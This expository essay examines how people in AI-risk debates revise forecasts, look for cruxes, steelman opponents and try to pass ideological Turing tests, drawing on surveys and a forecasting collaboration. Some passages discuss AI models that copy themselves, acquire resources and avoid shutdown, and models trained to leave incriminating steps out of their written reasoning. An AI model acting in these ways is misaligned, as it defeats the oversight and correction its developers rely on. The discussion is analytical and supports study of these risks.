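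Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many others revised their forecasts that month, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They were largely reacting to the same report, so their revisions aren't independent evidence.

Some writers remained sceptical. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's time horizons with figures on real work inside AI companies, counting tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as Google's. Both sides could be right, since AI may speed up research a great deal without completing long, messy tasks alone. But a writer who had said they would change their mind "when AI can do a month's work" could now choose between a measure that meets this condition and one that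 falls far short of it.

### An audience before and after a talk

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded.

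The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down. The table groups them by how much they said they already knew about the arguments. (It leaves out the one person who knew nothing, except in the last row.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Same | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
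| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

This survey had no control group, so it was not an experiment. The speaker was also one of its two authors, the audience had chosen to come, and some people may have felt obliged to report more worry after the talk. The fall among experts reflects two people's answers.

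A rise of six points is compatible with sound reasoning by the audience. They all heard the same arguments, and if those were better than expected, most people should have moved the same way. But everyone knew that Soares would argue for danger, so merely learning that he had arguments shouldn't have changed anyone's mind. Anyone who expected to leave six points more worried should already have been that worried on arrival.

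Newcomers may have moved most because more of the arguments were new to them or because they were easier to persuade, and the survey doesn't show which. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and those who raised their probabilities tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of genuine belief updating, but a skilful talk for a false conclusion could have the same effect. The survey would have been more informative if it had asked people beforehand which answers from Soares would raise or lower their estimates.

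### Psychologists who withdrew their trust

For comparison, researchers in academic psychology have tried to make it normal to disown a published finding. In 2016 Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses" that she had helped to report. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. The project invited psychologists to explain publicly why they had lost confidence in the main result of one of their own papers. The cause had to be a flaw in the theory or methods for which the author took responsibility. Failed replications by others didn't count, because the organizers wanted the cases that were hardest to admit.

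The public response was overwhelmingly positive, and the website had about 4,700 page views. But in the first round, which lasted until July 2018, the project received statements about only six studies. Seven more came after the team posted a draft of its paper. A separate survey of scientists suggested that such doubts are common but rarely become public, though the respondents were volunteers, so the survey can't establish how common. People were evidently more willing to praise these admissions than to make them, and LessWrong's promise of applause for saying "oops" may not be enough to get people to admit mistakes either.

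The statements contain details that no outsider could have known. Christopher Chabris reported in 1992 that chess masters recognise positions better with the right half of the brain. In his statement, he disclosed that he and his co-author had analysed the data in many ways, tried several rules for excluding unusual trials, and picked an uncommon one that suited their hypothesis. "These claims may be true, but not because of our experiment," he wrote. He was returning to roughly the credence he would have had without the study.

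In another case, a colleague who wanted to use Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine's open data for a workshop questioned their statistical model. After a couple of days of checking, they found that their key result was no longer significant and asked the journal to retract the paper. They could act quickly because someone else could rerun the analysis. Forum authors whose posts rest on small experiments could also publish their data and code, and promise to withdraw the claim if a reasonable reanalysis makes the effect disappear.

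## Cruxes and double crux

An author who promises to withdraw a claim if a reanalysis fails tells critics what to check. Most alignment arguments have no data to reanalyse, but an author can still name a crux, the belief that the conclusion depends on. In the invented post on AI reasoning, the crux was that further training will make models' written reasoning harder to follow.

A crux is a belief that is crucial to one person's side of a disagreement. In 2016, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning at workshops, published a procedure in which two people look for a *double crux*, a belief that is crucial to both sides.

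### What counts as a double crux

Suppose you believe some claim A and your partner doesn't. Another claim, B, is a double crux if:

- you believe B and your partner doesn't;
- you would give up A if B turned out to be false;
- your partner would accept A if B turned out to be true.

In CFAR's example, A is the claim that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Two people who have found a double crux both hold that if B is true then A is true, and if B is false then A is false. They still disagree about uniforms, but they agree about what would settle the matter. CFAR counts this as a success even before anyone investigates B, as does Sabien in *Double Crux*, a chapter of its handbook.

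Taken literally, the three conditions allow A to be its own double crux, since you would give up A if it turned out to be false. So B must also be easier to check than A. CFAR recommends choosing a B that is more concrete than A. If B is still too vague, the pair can look for a C that B depends on, and keep going until they reach something they can look up or test.

The if-then statements suit people who are certain better than people who hold credences. The invented author gives 80% to the crux (B) and 70% to a leading company announcing that it no longer relies on reading its models' reasoning (A). With those figures, "if B, then A" holds only about 88% of the time.

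### The procedure on one disagreement

Suppose that a critic puts only 20% on such an announcement by the end of 2028. CFAR's procedure has five steps.

1. *Find a disagreement.* It can be a difference in confidence, such as 70% against 20%.
2. *Make it concrete.* The two list the companies that count as "leading". They agree that an announcement means a published safety report in which a company says it no longer treats this check as evidence that a model is safe.
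3. *Look for double cruxes.* Each writes down their own cruxes before hearing the other's. The author writes that training will make the reasoning harder to follow. The critic writes that no company would advertise the loss of a safeguard. When they compare lists, the critic turns out to agree with the author's 80%, so only the critic's crux is in dispute. The author thinks that a company in this position would make an announcement 88% of the time. The critic's figures imply 25% (0.2/0.8).
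4. *Imagine the answer.* The author imagines learning that companies keep quiet about lost safeguards, and the 70% collapses. The critic imagines learning that they own up, but would still only go up to 50%, because 2028 is soon. The two have found another disagreement, about timing.
5. *Repeat.* They look for something easier to check than what companies will do in 2028. One candidate is whether any of them has ever publicly withdrawn a claim about safety, which they can find out by reading old safety reports.

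The post named a crux for its author, but it didn't help resolve this disagreement because the critic already accepted it. A post can only offer its author's cruxes, and the author won't know whether any of them is a double crux until someone who disagrees replies.

Naming a crux saves effort because people know the structure of their own beliefs better than their opponents do. In an ordinary argument, as Sabien points out, people have a reason to hide what their view depends on. Someone might give eleven supporting points, only one of which is the crux, and hope that the opponent wastes time on the other ten. Two people who both want the truth can instead tell each other which point to attack.

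Double crux depends on both people wanting the truth. CFAR distinguishes a strong version, in which both people know the procedure and have agreed to use it, from a weak version, in which one person tries to steer the conversation alone. Most comment threads are closer to the weak version. If the other person is already angry, a request to discuss "the underlying reasons for our beliefs" can sound like a trap.

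### Views without a crux

Many views rest on several weak reasons, none of which is a crux. CFAR gives the example of a person with eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, and advises them to say so and carry on. Suppose each reason has an independent 70% chance of being right. The chance that at least five are right is about 81%. If a critic refutes one, the chance falls to 65%, so the person should still hold the view, though less firmly. If the critic refutes a second, it falls to 42%. Someone who concedes a point without changing sides may therefore be reasoning well, but repeated concessions should eventually change their mind.

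People can also be wrong about their own cruxes. Someone who supports school dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften class differences might see good evidence against both effects and still support dress codes. Sabien allows for this, and suggests that such a person had other, unstated reasons. The fourth step of the procedure is supposed to catch the problem early, but it relies on people predicting their own reactions.

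Sabien argues that if two moral, intelligent people capable of mature reasoning disagree, they must have different underlying beliefs. This doesn't follow, because they might want different things or give the same facts different weight. Two people can agree about every past prediction of technological disaster and still disagree about how much the failed ones count against the next, in which case no fact they could look up would be a double crux for them.

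There is little evidence about how well the procedure works. CFAR reported that even clumsy attempts seemed to increase understanding and reduce conflict, and asked readers to send in anecdotes. Sabien's chapter is marked "Preliminary/tentative" and reports some early success but no formal study. One reader replied with a case that had gone badly. Several rationalists who practised double crux disagreed about a question comparable to whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly, although none of them knew the subject. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have consulted a textbook. This is one person's account, but forum discussions of AI policy or computer hardware could easily fail in the same way.

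### How much a crux is worth

A more flexible approach is to treat being a crux as a matter of degree. A question is worth more if its answer would change a person's forecast a lot, and if the answer that would do so is reasonably likely. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example. Someone puts a 25% chance on AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. They think some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, they will go down to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, they will go up to 29.7%. These numbers average out to 25%, as the rule about expected evidence requires:

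0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The person expects to move by 18.8 points with a probability of 20% and by 4.7 points otherwise, which is 7.5 points on average. But a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%, so Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure. If p is today's forecast and q is the forecast after the answer, the size of the change is

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

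The value of the question is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities. With natural logarithms, D is 0.123 for the drop to 6.2% and 0.0057 for the rise to 29.7%, so the value is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029. Asking an infallible oracle whether the catastrophe will happen would have the highest possible value, which is 0.562 for someone who puts its probability at 25%. The question in the example has about 5% of that value.

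On this scale, a crux in CFAR's strict sense scores 100%, because resolving it settles the question. If someone had eight reasons for a belief and any five were enough to support it, each reason would score much lower, but above zero.

A second measure estimates how much the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. In an imaginary case from the same report, Alice thinks extinction by 2100 has a 1% chance and Bob thinks it has a 40% chance. They both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Because they disagree only about whether the growth will happen, this is a double crux expressed in probabilities. By 2030 they would know whether it had, and would nearly agree about extinction either way.

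### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Researchers have looked for such a question in the dispute over AI risk. In an adversarial collaboration, investigators with clashing theories design studies together to test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023, after its earlier persuasion tournament had left experts and superforecasters far apart. The results appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

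The institute recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI, whom the institute expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

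The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions, which participants answered in about ten minutes each, and chose four for participants to work on for an hour.

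The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because, they said, governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, four lowered their forecasts and five raised them, not counting one who was correcting a typo.

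Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the lists mostly matched what the other side had said. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

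### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". It was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The runner-up was best for seven.

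Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators report the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combined the two estimates of the finding's probability into one of about 22%, and reported that the gap should shrink from 22.7 points to about 21.5. (A plain average of the last two gaps gives 21.7. The published figure seems to apply a 5.35% reduction from the logarithmic measure to the gap in percentage points.)

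If evaluators report the finding, Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes, so their disagreement grows. It shrinks only if they don't report it and Yael becomes less worried.

Yael has no reason to expect even this much convergence. By her own probabilities, her average future forecast is the same as today's, and the average gap stays at 22.7 points. Blake, who thinks the finding is less likely, should expect the gap to fall to about 20.9 points. The expected convergence comes almost entirely from the chance that Blake is right about the evaluators and Yael lowers her forecast, because if Yael is right, Blake's forecast rises by only 0.02 points.

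The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance of occurring. A sceptic at 0.1% could not coherently expect a big change, because anyone who saw more than a 10% chance of going above 1% would already have to be above 0.1%.

The question stays open until 31 December 2030 unless an evaluator reaches a positive conclusion first. METR's time horizons changed many forecasts in 2026, but they don't resolve the question, because a model could do a day's programming without being able to obtain money or computers for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary said that, on one reading, the condition about avoiding shutdown is much harder than the others for models that need specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers to meet. If evaluators find the first two abilities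 and part of the third, the two sides may disagree about whether the question has resolved.

Participants may also disagree about what a positive answer means. Some of the concerned participants said it would reassure them, since it would show that evaluators can catch such abilities in time. Others would be more worried, because dangerous AI would have arrived sooner than they expected.

### Different cruxes, and the opinions of friends

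The questions that mattered most to one side usually mattered little to the other. The table gives the value of several questions to the median member of each group, as a share of an oracle's value.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0% |
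| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

The question about evaluators is the only one here that both sides found fairly informative. The concerned participants mostly wanted to know whether alignment research would succeed. The sceptics wanted to know whether AI would have any practical way to kill everyone, and whether it would seek power.

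For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic explained that these researchers thought very differently and weren't persuasive now, so their changing sides later wouldn't be persuasive either.

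Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated their peers as a source of information than that they simply conformed, since a sensible person who changes sides has probably seen something new. That is reasonable, but it makes for an unhelpful crux. A critic who is told "I would change my mind if Paul Christiano did" has nothing to investigate except what would change Christiano's mind. And if everyone in a group is waiting for the others, good evidence may take a long time to persuade any of them.

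Some popular topics had no value to the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI systems, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. A long post on one of these topics is unlikely to shift anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction, though the topic may matter for other reasons. The wording of some questions may have been the problem. Both groups cared whether AI systems tend to seek power whatever their goals, but a question about four peer-reviewed examples had no value, partly because some participants thought such examples would be easy to produce.

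### Did the search fail?

On one reading, the project is evidence against looking for cruxes at all. Intelligent, paid participants spent two months on it with the help of moderators, and their best shared crux was expected to reduce their disagreement by about a twentieth.

Their answers also suggest that people don't know their own cruxes very well. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new AI policies to change their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political response to AI. Another question concerned two AI disasters, the second worse than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median forecast after such disasters was 37%, well above their starting forecast. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, so they now treated the disasters as a reason to worry less. Individual answers in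 the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%. If more thought can reverse a crux, readers shouldn't put much trust in one that an author added to a post quickly.

On the other reading, the search succeeded, because it revealed that the dispute is about something deeper than AI. The two sides agreed on more than is apparent from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives miserable, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans in 2450 as the main force shaping the future, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

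Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the dispute to how the two groups reason. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI. One of them observed that sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned list the things that must all go right for it to survive. If a list has four independent items, each with a 60% chance, all four happen about 13% of the time. The risk of extinction is then 13% using the sceptics' list and 87% using the concerned participants' list. Discoveries about AI before 2030 are unlikely to show which list to start from.

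This explanation fits the participants' comments, but the project didn't test it. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader pointed out that trusting long arguments is a worldview only if the concerned participants do it on other subjects too, and that it may be special pleading if they do it only for AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a long argument, whatever their general habits, while people who expect continuity can just point to history. The institute wants to find out whether the same people would divide the same way on other topics.

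Commenters also disagreed about whether the sceptics' resistance is evidence against the case for AI risk. One, a superforecaster who hadn't taken part in this project, argued that if an argument fails to persuade careful people who have spent many hours on it, its supporters should trust it less. A participant replied that the institute had picked these sceptics because they disagreed, and that they had earned their good records on geopolitical questions that resolve within months. The superforecaster answered that the earlier tournament hadn't selected its superforecasters for scepticism, and arguments had barely changed their minds either. This fairly answers the point about selection but not the one about track records.

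The low figure for the best crux is also weaker evidence of failure than it looks. It covers only one question, and the institute didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together. A few moderately informative questions together could close much more of the gap than any one alone. A question that resolves by 2030 also gives only limited evidence about 2100. So the project is good evidence that these 22 people had no single near-term double crux, but weaker evidence of a clash of worldviews, which is mostly a name for the disagreement the questions left unexplained.

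## Steelmanning, charity and the ideological Turing test

The sceptics and the worried experts could mostly list each other's arguments, and their forecasts hardly changed. Rationalists disagree about whether listing an opponent's arguments accurately is the right goal. Some would rather improve an opponent's argument before answering it, as the invented post on AI reasoning did when it said that its critics' argument "has a better form".

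### Three practices with different aims

*Steelmanning* means answering a stronger version of an argument than its author gave. The name comes from the straw man, a weak version that is easy to refute. The aim is to find whatever truth there is in a rival view, so it doesn't matter whether anybody believes the stronger version.

The *principle of charity* comes from philosophy and concerns the meaning of words. If a remark could mean several things, the listener should choose a meaning that makes the speaker sound reasonable. When somebody says they fell asleep on the bank and woke up covered in mud, a charitable listener takes "bank" to mean a riverbank. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) points out that charity applies only where there is an ambiguity to resolve, while a steelmanner edits arguments that were already clear.

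Charity can also have conflicting aims. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, notes that a reader can try to make a claim as true as possible, make it more consistent, fit it into a broader philosophy or remove its ugly implications. Some of these approaches make the claim easier to reject. For example, a reader puzzled by a judge's argument may "charitably" assume that it rests on the judge's political philosophy, and then dismiss both.

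The *ideological Turing test*, or ITT, checks whether someone can describe a view that other people actually hold. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011 in response to Paul Krugman's claim, quoted in Matuschak's *Ideological Turing test*, that liberals can explain what conservatives think but "the reverse is not true". In the procedure, which the Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* page reproduces, Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question them for an hour and vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian among five libertarians. On Econlib (2011), Caplan offered to bet that any libertarian with a doctorate from a top-ten programme would fool more voters than Krugman, arguing that libertarians have to learn Krugman's worldview to get their degrees.

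The law professor Ilya Somin tried a written version within days, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he blamed this partly on readers knowing he was a libertarian and partly on his using little aggressive rhetoric. People on the forums usually mean an easier test, in which the writer doesn't pretend to hold the view but summarizes it, and passes if the people who hold it would accept the summary as their own.

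The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly tells critics to restate a position so well that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." People often call this steelmanning, but Younis (2026) observes in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* that Dennett asks only for a clear and fair restatement, not a stronger argument.

### How the word fell out of favour

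The idea of steelmanning is older than Scott Alexander's blog, which some LessWrong users credit with pioneering it. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, traces it to a 2008 remark by Steven Kaas, made before the word was in use. Kaas wrote that people who want to win disputes refute an opponent's argument, while people who want to produce truth "fix" it and must then fight "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse".

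By 2016 "steelmanning" was familiar enough for the blogger Ozy Brennan to publish a post called *Against Steelmanning*, and Yudkowsky agreed in a comment. In 2017 he reminded people that he and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, were "on record" as saying it was bad. Davis finds this reversal alarming because people were told in 2008 to fix opponents' arguments since doing so produces truth, and were told by 2017 not to because two prominent people disapproved. This is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who also gave arguments.

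### The case against steelmanning

The main argument has four steps:

1. People who improve an argument have to decide what counts as an improvement, and they use their own beliefs to decide.
2. The argument's author has different beliefs, or there would be no dispute.
3. The improved version may therefore rest on premises that the author rejects, and leave out ones that the author considers essential.
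4. Whoever refutes that version has not answered the author.

In Noahpinion's *Against steelmanning*, the economics blogger Noah Smith illustrates the third step, crediting Brennan with the point. Smith had refused an editor's request to steelman Donald Trump's economic proposals. He opposes mass deportation. He might defend it by saying that it achieves little but that law and order must come first, which its supporters would find feeble. Or he might say that it would make room for much more legal immigration, which its supporters probably don't want. Either way, they would suspect him of presenting a weak case on purpose.

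Differences in values can have the same effect. Suppose someone opposes building more powerful AI because they think no company has the right to risk other people's lives. A steelmanner who thinks in terms of costs and benefits might turn this into a claim that the expected harm exceeds the expected gain, and then refute that claim without addressing the objection about rights.

The third step is only that the improved version "may" differ from the original, and nobody has measured how often it does. Karnofsky said steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". But Karnofsky and Yudkowsky have thought about their own arguments for much longer than most of their critics, so a critic's edits will usually make those arguments worse. Beginners may have a better experience when an expert repairs their arguments.

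Whether the fourth step matters depends on what readers want to know. Refuting an argument the author didn't make won't help them judge the author's reasoning, but the best argument for a conclusion is relevant to whether it is true, whoever thought of it.

In a comment on Brennan's post, Yudkowsky accepts steelmanning in some cases. Someone who has seen only a garbled popular account of a theory can use it to guess what an intelligent supporter might mean. In conversation with someone worth respecting, he would offer a steelman only to reveal his own assumptions, or to say that he accepts the conclusion for a different reason and ask whether that is enough to move on. The other person may say it isn't, because the exact argument matters later.

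Bensinger (2022) collects these remarks and adds his own in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*. He thinks people in a discussion should mostly learn about the subject, look for cruxes and try to pass each other's ITTs, which for him means describing the other person's beliefs and reasoning correctly, though not necessarily in their jargon. He considers what someone believes a factual question, and compares steelmanning to treating it as a game in which every player deserves some points. He also thinks steelmanning makes mistakes harder to notice, because if others keep replacing someone's bad argument with a better one, that person may never learn that it was bad.

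Bensinger objects even more to "charity", because people use the word both for being friendly and for having accurate beliefs about others. These can conflict, since an accurate account of someone's view may be unflattering. The word also lets someone whose claim leads to an absurd conclusion call the critic uncharitable without explaining what else the claim could mean. He would keep civility as a separate goal and drop the word "charity".

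### Davis's reply

Davis thinks Bensinger has this backwards. The ITT measures how well a person can model someone else's beliefs, but people usually argue to learn about the world. Davis couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and doesn't mind, having strong reasons to doubt it exists and too little time to study its defenders. Davis also doesn't want critics to have to pass an ITT first, because that would make it harder to point out flaws.

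Fixing a flawed criticism is an ordinary part of thinking. If a critic's objection contains a mistake but the repaired objection exposes a real weakness, an author who rebuts only the original misses that weakness. Programmers often accept a colleague's suggested change to their code with changes of their own, and they have no special name for doing so.

The comparison with code is apt, but it makes steelmanning look more reliable than it is. A programmer who misunderstands a suggestion often finds out when the program fails, whereas nothing comparable alerts an author who misunderstands an argument. The altered version may seem better to the author because it fits what they already believed.

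This is the most serious difficulty for Davis, since nobody can reliably strengthen an argument they haven't understood. A premise that looks like a blunder may turn out to be the one the whole argument depends on. Someone who doesn't understand an argument may still find a good one for the same conclusion, but they should present it as a new argument. Davis accepts that some people who think they are steelmanning produce something worse than the original, and calls the ITT a "crucial remedy" for them. But needing the remedy often would be a sign that one should find better people to talk to.

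In the comments, one LessWrong member suggested that steelmanning is best for positions and the ITT for people. Someone deciding whether a claim is true needs the strongest arguments on both sides, and someone trying to persuade or negotiate with a particular person needs to know what that person thinks. This distinction settles most of the dispute, though not which situation is more common. Someone writing a forum post is often in both situations, because they want to find the truth about AI and also to answer named critics.

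### One dispute in three versions

The invented post on AI reasoning said critics think models are too weak to hide anything, and offered a stronger version of their argument. The table shows what a critic might have meant and what happens when the critic steelmans the author in return.

| | The critic's argument | The author's argument |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | Models are too weak to hide anything. | Further training will make models' written reasoning harder to follow, so companies will lose a check on bad behaviour. |
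| As the other side steelmans it | A model can't finish a dangerous task without writing the steps down. | Faster, cheaper models will write garbled notes, so engineers will struggle to find faults in their products. |
| As its holder would accept it | Models have no lasting aims, so they have nothing to hide. Misleading reasoning is just a mistake, and better models make fewer mistakes. | Training rewards good results whether or not the text shows how the model got them. A model could learn to leave out steps that its makers would object to. |

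A charitable reader would take the critic's "anything" to mean anything dangerous, since a model can obviously keep a secret number in a guessing game. Charity doesn't help with "weak", which could mean that models lack ability or that they lack purposes of their own. Both readings are reasonable, so the author can only find out which is right by asking the critic.

The author assumed that "weak" referred to ability and replied that the argument is true today but will fail as models improve. This answers the steelman but not the critic, who expects improvement to make the reasoning *more* trustworthy.

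The critic makes a similar mistake in the other direction. A critic who thinks of AI as a product will naturally turn a warning about concealment into one about quality control, and can then reply that customers will pay for models whose work they can check. This is a decent answer to the steelman, but it doesn't address the original warning, because customers wouldn't notice a step that a model had learned to leave out.

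Both steelmen have some value. The one about dangerous tasks helps the author predict when the check will fail, which the critic's own argument doesn't. The mistake in the invented post was to present this steelman as a better form of what critics say. The author could have stated the critic's view in words the critic would accept, and then added, "A different argument worries me more." Sending the critic those two sentences before publication would have taken little effort.

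### How well people imitate their opponents

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, tested how well people can give their opponents' reasons. They recruited 600 people in the UK, 100 from each side of disputes over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if a member of the imitated side rated it at least as high as that side's average rating of its own reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number.

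| Side imitated | Mean rating of its own reasons | Mean rating of imitations | Imitations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Supporters of Covid-19 vaccines | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Opponents of Covid-19 vaccines | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
| Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |

The imitations did slightly worse than the genuine reasons in every case. Some of them benefited from editing, because the researchers put every reason into the first person and removed the insults. For example, a remark about "idiots" who think vaccines will make them magnetic became "I think I will become magnetic". The standard for imitating non-vegans was also low. Non-vegans were lukewarm about the reasons for their own diet, and their average rating rounded down to 4, so an imitation passed if a rater neither agreed nor disagreed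 with it.

Americans did even better in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In 2019, 902 Democrats and Republicans each wrote at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to one of the two parties. Half told the truth, and the rest pretended to belong to the other party. Another 746 people read 16 statements each and guessed which were real. Writers and readers could both earn a bonus. Readers did no better than chance, even with statements that claimed to come from their own party, and their confident guesses were no more accurate than the others. Writers couldn't predict how convincing they would be, and strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates.

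This result depends on the readers' ability as well as the writers'. A statistical model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that people missed. A commenter also objected that readers couldn't ask questions. Caplan's judges would have had an hour to question people with doctorates, which might quickly expose an impostor who can only recite a party's slogans.

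Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, got a less encouraging result. He paid supporters and opponents of Barack Obama's health care law to describe the most common arguments on both sides, and compared their answers using language-processing software. According to Experimental History's summary, people were not good at pretending to hold the other view. Health care may be a harder subject than veganism, but the tests also differ. People can agree with a reason they would never have given themselves, so it is easier to win a rater's agreement than to match the arguments people really make.

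Forum authors should therefore be cautious about claiming to have passed an ITT just because a few opponents approved of a summary. Such approval is still useful for ruling out gross misunderstandings.

### Does passing go with better judgement?

Caplan called the ability to state opposing views as well as their supporters "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". None of these experiments tested that claim, because none checked whether people who passed were right more often. Brand and colleagues deliberately asked only for reasons that the other side would give, not for good ones.

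They did find that people who passed thought better of their opponents, but in the Brexit group the difference was tiny. An estimated 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, under the rule used in the table above, 58% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 56% of those who failed. Under a stricter rule, which required raters to "agree" or "strongly agree" with an imitation, the figures were 70% and 44%. But only 32% of vegans' imitations passed under the stricter rule, compared with 71% of non-vegans', so it largely compares non-vegans with vegans, who have more reason to think the other side immoral.

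People who said they often read about a subject, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. Under the stricter rule, those who said they did either on veganism were less likely to pass. This suggests that years of arguing about AI may not teach people what the other side thinks, although participants may have misreported how much they read.

Practising the test may change people even if passing it doesn't show wisdom. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had 203 participants argue about issues such as abortion law, either in writing or in an anonymous online debate. The researchers randomly assigned each person to defend their own side or the opposite one. Participants earned more if judges thought they had the better argument and weren't pretending. Those who argued the opposite side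 felt warmer towards their opponents afterwards and moved towards the opponents' position. About two weeks later the shift in position remained, but the warmth had lasted only among those who had debated. (The comparison between formats is weak, because all the debates took place in earlier terms and the writing sessions came shortly after the 2024 US presidential election.)

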